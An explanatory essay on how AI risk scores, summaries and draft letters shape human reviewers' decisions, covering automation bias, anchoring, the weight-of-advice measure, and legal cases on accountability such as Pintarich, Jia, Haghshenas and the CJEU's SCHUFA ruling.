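# How AI pre-analysis shapes human decisions about people, and who answers for them

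## What changes when an AI analyses the case before a person decides

AI pre-analysis is any AI output about a case, such as a risk score or a draft letter, that a human reviewer sees before deciding. Benefits agencies use it to sort claims, hospitals to read scans, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and insurers to judge whether a treatment is necessary. In most of these settings, a person still signs the decision. The ethical questions are whether that person actually decided anything and who answers for the result.

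The reviewer is the person who receives the AI's output and approves, changes or rejects the outcome. The decision-maker is the person or body that has the authority to decide and must answer for the decision. Sometimes that is the reviewer, but often it is the agency or company the reviewer acts for. The affected person is the one whose money, liberty, treatment or job is at stake.

### One claim, from file to appeal

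In an invented case, Ms Hale, a 54-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged spine, claims an incapacity benefit. Her country's law entitles anyone whose capacity for work is below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 to receive it. She fills in a form and attaches a letter from her doctor, a physiotherapist's report and a page she wrote about her bad days.

Whoever chooses the questions on an agency's claim form makes a judgement about each claim before the claimant submits it. A form might ask a claimant whether she can lift five kilograms. She can, but she then spends the next day in bed. The form has nowhere to record that, so she ticks yes. Real forms fail in the same way. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, describes an assessor for a state care programme who, because a claimant was an amputee, recorded that the claimant had no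 foot problems.

The agency's system returns a capacity score of 80, which depends on what its developers chose to predict. Nobody can observe capacity for work directly, so they trained the system to predict whether past claimants had returned to work within a year, which payroll records show. Some of those people returned because they could not pay the rent. The same chapter describes a real health-care algorithm whose developers used the cost of care as a measure of need. The algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would gain from extra care because their care tended to cost less than that of other patients who were equally ill.

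A manager at the agency has decided that claims scoring above 70 go into a fast queue, where reviewers have ten minutes for each. The reviewer opens Ms Hale's claim and sees a score of 80, a recommendation to refuse, a six-line summary and a draft letter. He has to click again to see the documents. He reads the doctor's letter, skips the physiotherapist's report, decides that 80 is too high and settles on 60. That is still above 50, so he refuses the claim. In the refusal letter, he gives her ability to lift five kilograms as the reason and leaves out the score, so Ms Hale does not know about the prediction and cannot dispute it.

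When the claimant appeals, the appeals officer has to decide whether to consider the claim afresh or only check that the refusal was reasonable. The officer also has to decide whether to look at the score before reading the file. If the officer looks at the score first, their opinion is no more independent of the system than the reviewer's was.

The person who wrote the form, the developers and the manager all made judgments that affected this claim without having heard of Ms Hale, but only the reviewer's name is on the refusal. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), by the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi, argues that automation hides the human choices in a decision without removing them. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm follows from choices spread across people like this and no one seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible.

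### What a score, a recommendation, a summary and a draft can hide

Research on automation divides the handling of information into four stages: acquiring it, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses this scheme, which also helps to sort the outputs on the reviewer's screen. The summary does part of his reading (acquisition), the score does part of his analysis, the recommendation selects the action, and the draft letter begins to carry it out.

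A score reduces a claimant's file to one number, so two people with very different cases can both score 80. Solove and Matsumi argue that scoring creates an illusion of comparability, and that choosing which elements count is a value judgement. The reviewer cannot tell from the number alone what the system predicts, which facts drove the result or how wide the margin of error is. Nor can the reviewer tell whether the developers tested the system on thousands of spinal injuries or on a dozen.

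A recommendation adds another decision, about how high the score must be before the agency turns someone down. That threshold trades off wrongful refusals against wrongful payments, which is a policy choice, but the reviewer sees only which side of it Ms Hale fell on. People also seem to over-rely more on systems that recommend a specific action than on systems that only support analysis, according to earlier research reported in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026).

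A summary doesn't show what it leaves out. Suppose the six lines omit the physiotherapist's remark that Ms Hale cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. Nothing on the screen prompts the reviewer to look for it, and he would have to read the file to find it, which the agency bought the summaries to spare him. A summary can also include a fact but omit the reason for it. It is true that Ms Hale "missed two appointments", but a reviewer who knows she could not climb onto the bus will read that differently.

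When an AI system drafts a decision, it also writes the reasons before any person has decided, so the reviewer who signs may be adopting an argument that he never made. Working from the draft may also change the reviewer's own opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a chatbot's help with writing shifted the opinions in the text, and the writers' own opinions, towards those that the model suggested. If the reviewer agrees with the draft after editing it, his agreement is therefore weak evidence that it is right.

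### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias means relying on an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong or incomplete. Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, as when the reviewer refuses Ms Hale on the system's recommendation although her doctor's letter in the file contradicts it. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the reviewer passes over a hospital admission in the file that calls for an urgent payment because the system did not flag it.

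The early evidence came from aviation. In a 1992 simulator study recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist displayed an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

A reviewer who follows a wrong score is biased in this sense only if he had access to evidence that could have exposed the error. Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that stem from an unreasonable workload. In Ms Hale's case, that exclusion moves the question of responsibility from the reviewer to the manager who allowed him ten minutes.

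They then separate weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the reviewer never looks at the contrary evidence, which they regard as negligence. In the strong form, the reviewer reads it but follows the system anyway, trusting its output over his own judgement. An instruction to read the whole file would help against the weak form but do little against the strong one. As evidence of the strong form, they cite a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues published in 2024. Among players who had already judged their partner very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. A game between strangers is quite different from deciding benefits claims, but it shows people overriding an assessment they had already made.

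Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational where it reliably outperforms people on a task that people cannot check. Some people also defer too little and discount a system that does better than they do, a pattern known as algorithm aversion.

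Anchoring happens when a first figure or opinion pulls a later judgement towards it, even if the person judging means to be independent. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) applies this idea, from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 work, to AI suggestions. A careful reviewer could read every page of Ms Hale's file and still end up nearer to 80 than if he had not seen that number. Anchoring is stronger when people have little time, according to research cited in *Bias in the Loop*. Romeo and Conti also report an experiment in which people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to go along with wrong suggestions.

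### Measuring the shift

Psychologists measure this pull with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, a person makes an initial judgement, receives advice and then makes a final judgement. For numerical answers, the comparison gives a quantity called weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses the standard formula:

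weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the reviewer had read Ms Hale's file before seeing any output and put her capacity at 40. The system then returns 80, and he settles on 60. He has moved 20 of a possible 40 points, so the weight he gave the advice is 0.5. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a weight of 1 means the person has adopted the model's figure, and 0.5 means they have averaged it with their own. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing.

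Ms Hale loses the benefit when the reviewer moves halfway towards the system's figure, even though that looks like a fair compromise, because she qualified at 40 and does not at 60. Where the law sets a threshold, a reviewer can reach the system's outcome even if he gives its figure no more weight than his own.

A weight of 0.5 on advice is plausible. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tend to weigh their own opinion more heavily than an adviser's, which implies a weight on advice below 0.5. In a recent forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. When they saw recommendations from two AI systems together, the fitted weight on their own first forecast was only 0.35. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use a simpler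 measure, the share of cases in which people drop their first answer for the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction.

All of these measures need a first estimate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the researcher has the person's own prediction from before they saw the AI's. In the actual review of Ms Hale's claim, the reviewer made no such prediction, because he saw the AI's 80 before he read anything about her. The agency's records contain only the advice of 80 and the decision of 60, which are consistent with many different weights. The weight is 0 if he would have said 60 unaided, 0.5 if he would have said 40, and two thirds if he would have said 20. Neither an auditor nor the reviewer himself can tell which is true, because he never formed an independent opinion.

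Approvals are even less informative. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's initial decision already matches the AI's advice (the divisor in the formula is then zero). Without an initial decision, any approval could be either a considered view that happens to match or a rubber stamp. An agency whose reviewers accept 95 of 100 recommendations therefore can't tell from that figure whether they considered any of them. It could send a random share of claims to reviewers without the AI's output and compare the results. That would show an average shift over many claims, but not what happened in hers.

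Forming a view first can also lead people to make worse use of advice. Yaniv and Choshen‐Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked people to estimate the calories in various foods using other people's estimates. Some participants knew what the food was, while others saw only a letter code and so could not form an opinion. The second group had an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for the informed group, because they weighed the advisers evenly while the informed group stuck to their own figures. The gap persisted when the researchers stopped asking for a first estimate, which suggests that people who know something about a question silently form one anyway.

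A reviewer may likewise get a hunch from the first lines of a file, but it would leave no record for anyone to check. The uninformed group's advantage also came from combining six separate estimates, whose errors partly cancel. The reviewer has one system and only his own reading of the file to offset its errors.

### The moral arguments for delegation and against it

The case for delegation starts from how badly people decide. Human judges are biased, slow and easily swayed, and each has seen only a limited range of cases. Solove and Matsumi, who oppose this argument, call it the "Awful Human Argument". One proponent they cite, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms can eliminate noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgements. If Ms Hale would win before one officer and lose before another, her income depends on luck. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* adds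 that people cannot plan their lives around decisions they cannot predict. Speed also matters morally, because a correct decision after nine months is little use to someone who runs out of rent money in the second month.

Delegation can also force an institution to be explicit about its goals. The chapter cites research on housing assistance in which authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely explained why. If they had built a predictive system, they would have had to name the outcome they wanted, and others could then have disputed it.

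The more modest "Better Together Argument" keeps the human and adds the machine's information, on the ground that more information is better than less. This is the usual justification for showing a reviewer AI pre-analysis, and Solove and Matsumi spend much of their essay explaining why the combination disappoints. Numbers draw attention away from whatever isn't quantified. In sentencing, they argue, people concentrate on whether a tool predicts reoffending accurately and neglect how much reoffending should count towards a sentence, which no prediction can settle. They also doubt accuracy as a standard because the question of how long a sentence should be, unlike whether someone committed a crime, may have no correct answer. Consistency can also spread harm, because a biased system can harm everyone in the same way, while a biased officer harms the people whose cases reach him.

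They also doubt that the human reviewer works as a check on the AI. People trust automated output too readily, and in one experiment they cite, warnings about a tool's limits had no significant effect on decisions. Officials who depart from the output may have to justify themselves at length, while those who follow it do not. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of doctors who risk being known as "overprescribers", and at worst losing their licence, if they prescribe outside the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. This pressure comes from the institution, so training reviewers to think more critically will not remove it.

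A language model can process Ms Hale's page about her bad days, so Solove and Matsumi's objection that automated decisions rely on quantifiable data is partly outdated. But the reviewer then depends on what the system selects from that page. Their pessimism about combining people and machines is also an empirical claim that will probably hold for some tasks and not others, and they grant that machines can help human judgement.

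Another argument against delegation, independent of error rates, is that Ms Hale is owed consideration by someone she could persuade, who can give her reasons and who will answer for the result. A person can consider a fact the form had no room for, and can notice when a rule is defeating its own purpose. An identifiable official also gives her somebody to argue with, whereas software tends to disperse responsibility until the decision seems to come from no one, according to the fairness chapter. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a matching duty on officials to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. Administrative law has older names for related failures: fettering of discretion, where officials bind themselves to a rule or tool instead of considering the individual case, and predetermination, where they have closed their minds in advance.

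Human officials are opaque as well, and in many offices a tired one with ten minutes per claim is hardly open to persuasion. Defenders of delegation can point this out, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues, with the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, that institutions require officials to give reasons precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to error. The automated process should therefore be compared with a whole procedure, including stated reasons and a chance to correct the file, rather than with one fallible mind.

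If only accuracy and consistency matter, a reviewer who never changes an accurate system's output is at worst an unnecessary expense. But if Ms Hale was owed a hearing, a reviewer whose mind nothing in her file could have changed has failed her, even if the refusal was correct. Where the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, how we should judge such a reviewer depends largely on whether their job is to keep decisions accurate and consistent or to give people a hearing.

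## The Pintarich tax case and the decision-maker's state of mind

When an official approves an outcome without considering it, a court may have to settle whether anyone made a decision. The Full Federal Court of Australia faced this question in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an appeal about a letter that a tax officer sent without reading. The software was an ordinary letter template rather than AI, but the judges' reasoning is relevant to any system that writes in an official's name.

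### A letter that the sender did not read

Joseph Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014, the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement showing that he owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, which the law allowed in some circumstances. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who had authority to act in the name of a Deputy Commissioner.

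The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February 2015, it would "all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing to take to his bank. Celantano's note of the call recorded a narrower arrangement, in which Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

Celantano then keyed some details into a template, one of hundreds on the office's system, and the system generated a letter that went out from another location. In the letter, dated 8 December, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including estimated interest. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the due date.

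Meanwhile, the office kept sending statements showing interest still owing. In May 2015 it refused the request, except for some interest that built up during its own delay, and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it told Pintarich that it had issued the December letter in error. In May 2016, after a fresh application, the Deputy Commissioner whose name was on that letter waived part of the interest. He accepted that the office had wrongly told Pintarich the lump sum would settle the debt, and that Pintarich had borrowed money as a result. But he thought the later statements should have alerted Pintarich.

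Pintarich argued that the office had already waived the interest in December 2014 and had no power to decide the matter again. Justice Tracey, who heard the case first, ruled against him in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), and Pintarich appealed.

### Two tests for whether anyone decided

All three appeal judges read the letter as Pintarich had, to mean that he would owe nothing more if he paid the lump sum on time. They disagreed about whether the letter was a decision.

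Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to waive the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing that conclusion. They took this from an earlier case about when a refugee tribunal's decision became final. The December letter was an outward act, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not believe he could waive so much, because an internal policy capped waivers by officers of his grade at $75,000, although his legal authority had no such limit. He had concluded only that Pintarich could have until the end of January to pay. The majority therefore dismissed the appeal.

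They accepted that people might see the result as unfair and feel unable to rely on letters from government agencies. They answered that the circumstances were "quite unusual", and that anyone claiming a letter did not reflect a real conclusion would usually need evidence.

Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. Celantano had the authority, was responsible for the request, and had deliberately started the process that produced the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter and signs it without checking for mistakes, but has still sent it. He accepted that there are limits, giving the example of a tax demand from a dog catcher, which anyone may safely ignore. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as officials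 and automated systems came to depend on each other. The bank, he noted, had relied on the letter too.

The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, the legal scholar Huggins (2018) calls the refusal a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision.

Suppose the agency in Ms Hale's invented case lets its system write and send letters without an officer's involvement. If a letter grants her the benefit, the majority's test allows the agency to disown it, because nobody reached a conclusion about her claim. Kerr's approach would probably bind the agency to the award, even if it was a mistake and nobody had considered it. His reasoning relied on Celantano's authority and deliberate act, so a letter sent without an officer goes beyond the facts of that case. But he also wrote that decision-making can now happen entirely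 without human mental input, and that the legal idea of a decision has to allow for this.

If the letter refuses her the benefit, the majority's test may suit her better, because she could argue that nobody has decided her claim yet and that the agency still has to consider it. On Kerr's approach, the refusal would stand until she persuaded someone to set it aside. The majority also left room for her to appeal against a refusal that nobody had thought about. They accepted that their test might not fit every issue, and distinguished a case in which a council granted one company a permit for beach polo and so refused a rival that wanted the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that the council had made a decision to refuse the rival, even without considering the refusal.

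The majority's safeguard weakens as automation spreads. It was that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown a letter, and in Pintarich's case the office had to call Celantano to explain what he had and had not thought about. When software writes the whole letter, the agency can always show that nobody reached a conclusion, but the recipient cannot tell this from the letter. Kerr's test holds the agency responsible for a letter it did not read, because it could have read it.

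Kerr noted that Australian law sometimes allows an agency bound in this way to treat its decision as void and decide again, if the decision contained a serious enough legal error. The Deputy Commissioner chose not to make that argument, which would have required him to identify an error of law instead of relying on his officer's state of mind. Pintarich also had possible arguments in contract and in estoppel (a rule that can hold someone to a statement on which another person has relied), but he raised them only on appeal, and the judges ruled that this was too late.

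### Statutes that treat a computer's output as the official's decision

A legislature can avoid the dispute by deeming a computer's output to be a decision of the official who holds the power. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Similarly, section 495A of the Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own, according to an article that Thompson co-wrote for the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Huggins cites a 2017 news report of 29 such provisions across 11 federal agencies. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, advises in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under a statute.

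Deeming identifies who must answer for the decision, but it does not ensure that anyone considered the case. Ms Hale would know whose decision to challenge, even though nobody had read her page about her bad days. It therefore matters when a human may step in. Under the Export Control Act, the responsible official can replace any computer decision they are satisfied is incorrect. The Migration Act is stricter. Thompson explains that section 495B allows a replacement only in specific circumstances, such as when the program was not working properly or the new decision would be more favourable to the applicant.

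A clause like section 495B might have protected Pintarich, because the tax office would have had to show something like a malfunction before it could replace the favourable letter with a worse decision. Showing that Celantano had not thought about the interest would not have been enough, and the template had arguably worked as designed when it printed its standard sentence. But deeming provisions generally cover decisions that involve little discretion, and waiving interest because it would be "fair and reasonable" requires judgement.

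A 2026 Australian bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the government's explanatory memorandum defines these to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. The majority in *Pintarich* held that there was no decision because no official had formed the necessary state of mind. Under the bill, a computer could form that state of mind instead of an official. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objects that the bill would make automated decisions harder to review.

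The background to this debate is Robodebt, an automated scheme that averaged people's incomes to work out how much they supposedly owed in overpaid welfare. It affected half a million people and cost taxpayers about $2 billion to put right, according to Santow and Sacher (2026). A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023. Its recommendations included that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services and give a body the power to audit automated decisions (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all of them, at least in principle.

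Three years later, Australia still has no such framework. The Attorney-General's Department reported in *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) on a public consultation that closed that January, and in July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one. On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) as the country's first mandatory framework for automated decisions in government. The bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website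 (2026).

Until a framework exists, people may not learn that a computer decided their case. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated them, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

### Fettering and improper delegation

The test in *Pintarich* is easy to meet when a human reviews the case. The reviewer who read one of Ms Hale's documents and changed 80 to 60 made a decision, because he had reached a conclusion and expressed it in a letter. Older doctrines govern whether he made it properly.

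Two of them, improper delegation and fettering, concern officials who give up their own judgement. An official improperly delegates a power by letting someone else exercise it when the statute does not allow that. An official fetters their discretion by, for example, blindly following a departmental policy. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the UK public sector, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue that officials who defer uncritically to an in-house algorithm risk fettering their discretion, while those who defer to an outside company's product risk delegating it to the developers.

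They conclude only that uncritical reliance "probably" breaches these principles, and that caution seems right. They surveyed policing, immigration, welfare and health care in six countries, and automation bias had not become a major concern for procedural fairness in any of them. So far, the argument rests more on principle than on decided cases.

It also fits the weak form of automation bias better than the strong form. A reviewer who never looks at the contrary evidence acts much like an official who applies a policy without considering the case, but a reviewer who reads that evidence and still follows the system has considered the claim. If he has good grounds to think the system is more reliable than he is, his deference is itself a judgement, and a court would have to decide whether the statute required his own view of Ms Hale's capacity or only the most accurate view available.

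In the guide, Zerilli and colleagues recommend that where a system performs substantially better than people at a task, the agency should effectively bar human operators from interfering with its outputs, because their changes tend to make the results worse. That may be sensible for a calculation. But if a statute gives an official discretion, and the legislature has not authorised the agency to restrict it, an agency that forbids the official to depart from the system's output imposes the kind of fetter they warn against.

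Australia's aged-care system shows how such a bar can work in practice. Human assessors collect information about an older person, and a mandatory tool then sets the level of funding. The iTnews report describes people who were reassessed at a lower level of support even though their health had declined, and assessors could not override the tool. The department received 834 requests for internal review after making the tool mandatory in November 2025. The Senate has since passed a bill requiring such tools to support assessors' professional judgement and not replace it, but the lower house had not yet passed the bill at the time of the report.

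### Predisposition and predetermination

An official can also fail the affected person by making up their mind too early. The leading Australian authority on such prejudgment is the High Court's decision in *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Jia* (2001). Jia Legeng, a Chinese national living in Australia, had gone to prison for offences against a former partner, including rape. A tribunal twice found that he was nevertheless of good character and so qualified for a visa. The immigration minister criticised the ruling on the radio and said he did not believe that people imprisoned for significant crimes were of good character. Two months later, the minister cancelled Jia's visa on character grounds.

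A majority of the Federal Court inferred that the minister's mind was closed and found actual bias. The High Court reversed that finding. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Gummow said that decision-makers need not start with a blank mind, as long as they are open to persuasion. Prejudgment amounts to bias only when a decision-maker's mind is so committed to a conclusion as to be "incapable of alteration, whatever evidence or arguments may be presented". Lawyers use "predisposition" for the permitted leaning and "predetermination" for a closed mind.

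On this standard, most of the effects psychologists have measured are lawful. The doctrine covers reviewers whom evidence cannot persuade, and an anchored reviewer is still open to persuasion. A single letter changed the view of Ms Hale's reviewer, though not by enough for her to qualify. A reviewer who moved only half as far as the evidence warranted would still meet the standard.

AI pre-analysis could still close a mind in the legal sense. After months of seeing the system proved right, a reviewer might come to believe that no doctor's letter could outweigh its score. He would then have committed himself to the system before Ms Hale applied, and nothing in her file could change that. A reviewer who clicks "approve" without thinking has no conclusion to be committed to, and his failure is closer to fettering, or to the missing mental process in *Pintarich*.

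Proving a closed mind would be very hard. The minister in *Jia* had spoken on the radio and written to the tribunal's president about the case, and even that was not enough. A benefits reviewer leaves no such record of his views, and his approval rate would not reveal a closed mind. Computer logs might show that he never opened the medical evidence, but that would be evidence of neglect rather than a closed mind. An agency could plant test claims with plainly wrong recommendations and see whether he corrected them. If he approved every recommendation, a court would have good evidence of his habits, though not direct evidence of what he thought about Ms Hale.

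The file may also help the agency. Before the minister decided, his officials sent him a minute setting out Jia's convictions, the tribunal's findings, the support he had from people who knew him and the hardship he would face if he had to leave. They leaned towards cancelling the visa but made no firm recommendation. Gleeson and Gummow regarded this as inconsistent with the view that the conviction settled the matter. An AI system could produce an equally balanced summary for every claim at almost no cost. If judges treated such summaries as signs of an open mind, an agency could build up evidence of careful consideration whether or not its reviewers read them.

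A claimant may do better to argue apprehended bias, which does not require proof of what the official thought. The test, quoted in Gatenby Law's *Case Summary*, is whether a fair-minded lay observer might reasonably apprehend that the decision-maker might not bring an impartial mind to the question. In a 2019 High Court case, a visa applicant argued apprehended bias because a government department had sent irrelevant and prejudicial material about him to the body reviewing his visa refusal. All five judges endorsed the observer test but split three to two on how it applied, according to CommBar Matters' *Apprehended Bias and the Fast Track Review of Visa Refusals*. A claimant could try to extend the argument to a misleading risk score at the top of a file. The agency would reply that a score, unlike the material in the 2019 case, is relevant to the decision, so the claimant would first have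 to show what was wrong with it.

### When the officer's name is enough

A Canadian judge was much less receptive to objections about software assistance. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. An officer at the embassy in Ankara refused the application, partly because his business plan forecast profits of more than $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas objected that the decision had relied on AI through Chinook, a program visa officers use to process applications, and that nobody had explained how the program affected outcomes.

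Justice Brown of the Federal Court of Canada (2023) dismissed the case. He accepted that AI had assembled material for the decision but found that a visa officer had made it. He therefore considered the use of AI "irrelevant" and saw the court's task as checking whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable. To hold otherwise, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance". He rejected a suggestion of bias in two sentences because nothing supported it.

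He may have been wrong about the software. The immigration department, IRCC, maintains in *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel-based tool that does not use AI. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* notes that, by the department's account, Chinook displays information from the case file and does not recommend decisions. If so, the case is weak authority on systems that score or recommend. Canadian law also requires relatively little procedural fairness for work permits, because applicants have no unqualified right to enter the country. A judge might demand more where someone stands to lose an income or their liberty.

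Brown's reasoning does not depend on those details, however. The letter in the Australian case bore the Deputy Commissioner's name, but the majority found that no one had reached the conclusion it expressed. Brown, by contrast, rejected the objection about AI because the officer was the author, and he presumed that the officer had considered all the evidence. Applicants can rebut that presumption, but they would need to know what the officer saw and did. In a 2024 case about the same software, another judge addressed how much applicants are entitled to know. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the judge's answer as "not much at all". British asylum cases now raise a similar issue about the disclosure of AI summaries.

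Judging a decision by its reasons protects people from arbitrary refusals, and the officer in Haghshenas's case had given specific reasons. It protects them less when software drafts the reasons. A language model can write a coherent refusal of Ms Hale's claim that cites the right section of the law and several facts from her file. A court that examines only the reasons could find them reasonable without learning that the reviewer had merely signed them. European data-protection law takes a different approach, based on how strongly a score influences the outcome, regardless of who signs the decision.

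## The SCHUFA ruling and when a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Much of the argument about the article concerns the word "solely". An organisation that places an employee between an automated system's output and the outcome can claim that the article does not apply, however little the employee does.

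### What Article 22 forbids

The article applies only if there is a decision, the processing behind it is solely automated, and the effect is serious enough. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It can use health data for such decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

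Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. An organisation that shows a human was involved may therefore escape both the prohibition and the duty to explain the system. European data-protection authorities tried to limit this in guidelines. According to the summary in Metikoš (2023), *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), the guidelines require that human involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision.

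If the GDPR applied to Ms Hale's claim, the agency would point to the reviewer, who read her doctor's letter and lowered the score from 80 to 60. She might do better to argue that the score was itself a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepted a similar argument in a case about a loan.

### The refused loan

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA sells scores that estimate how likely people are to do things such as repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group of people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as others in the group have.

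OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

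The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR where the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble mentions a "measure" that significantly affects someone, and the judges read the term broadly enough to cover the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores.

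On this reasoning, a human reviewer at the bank would not have helped SCHUFA, because no person took part in calculating the score. The majority in *Pintarich* asked whether an official had mentally reached a conclusion, whereas the CJEU asked how the score affected the applicant.

The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained it because lenders generally do not know how an agency calculates a score. Two companies could have left an applicant without an explanation by splitting the decision between them.

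The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the credit agency, not just the lender. The agency needs one of the three exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, according to the law firm Michalsons.

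### A duty that depends on the client's conduct

The ruling leaves credit agencies in an awkward position. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. An agency might sell scores to two banks, one of which refuses everyone below a fixed number, while the other often lends to low scorers who have steady jobs. The agency would be making automated decisions about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, even though it ran the same calculation for both.

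The agency does not control how heavily either bank relies on the score, and may not know. Its contracts could require clients to consider other evidence, but a bank whose staff barely read applications has little reason to tell the agency. Such a clause might do more to protect the agency from blame than to protect applicants. But an agency that designs and sells a score for lending decisions should expect lenders to rely on it. It also holds the information that an applicant needs, so the duty to explain is better placed with the agency than with the bank.

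The CJEU did not say how heavily a bank must rely on the score, except that refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" was enough. Like the approval rates discussed earlier, a refusal rate does not show whether staff followed the score or found the same missed payments themselves. Applications where the score and the other evidence disagree would be more informative. If the bank refuses even people whose low score comes from an obvious recording error, it is relying on the score very heavily.

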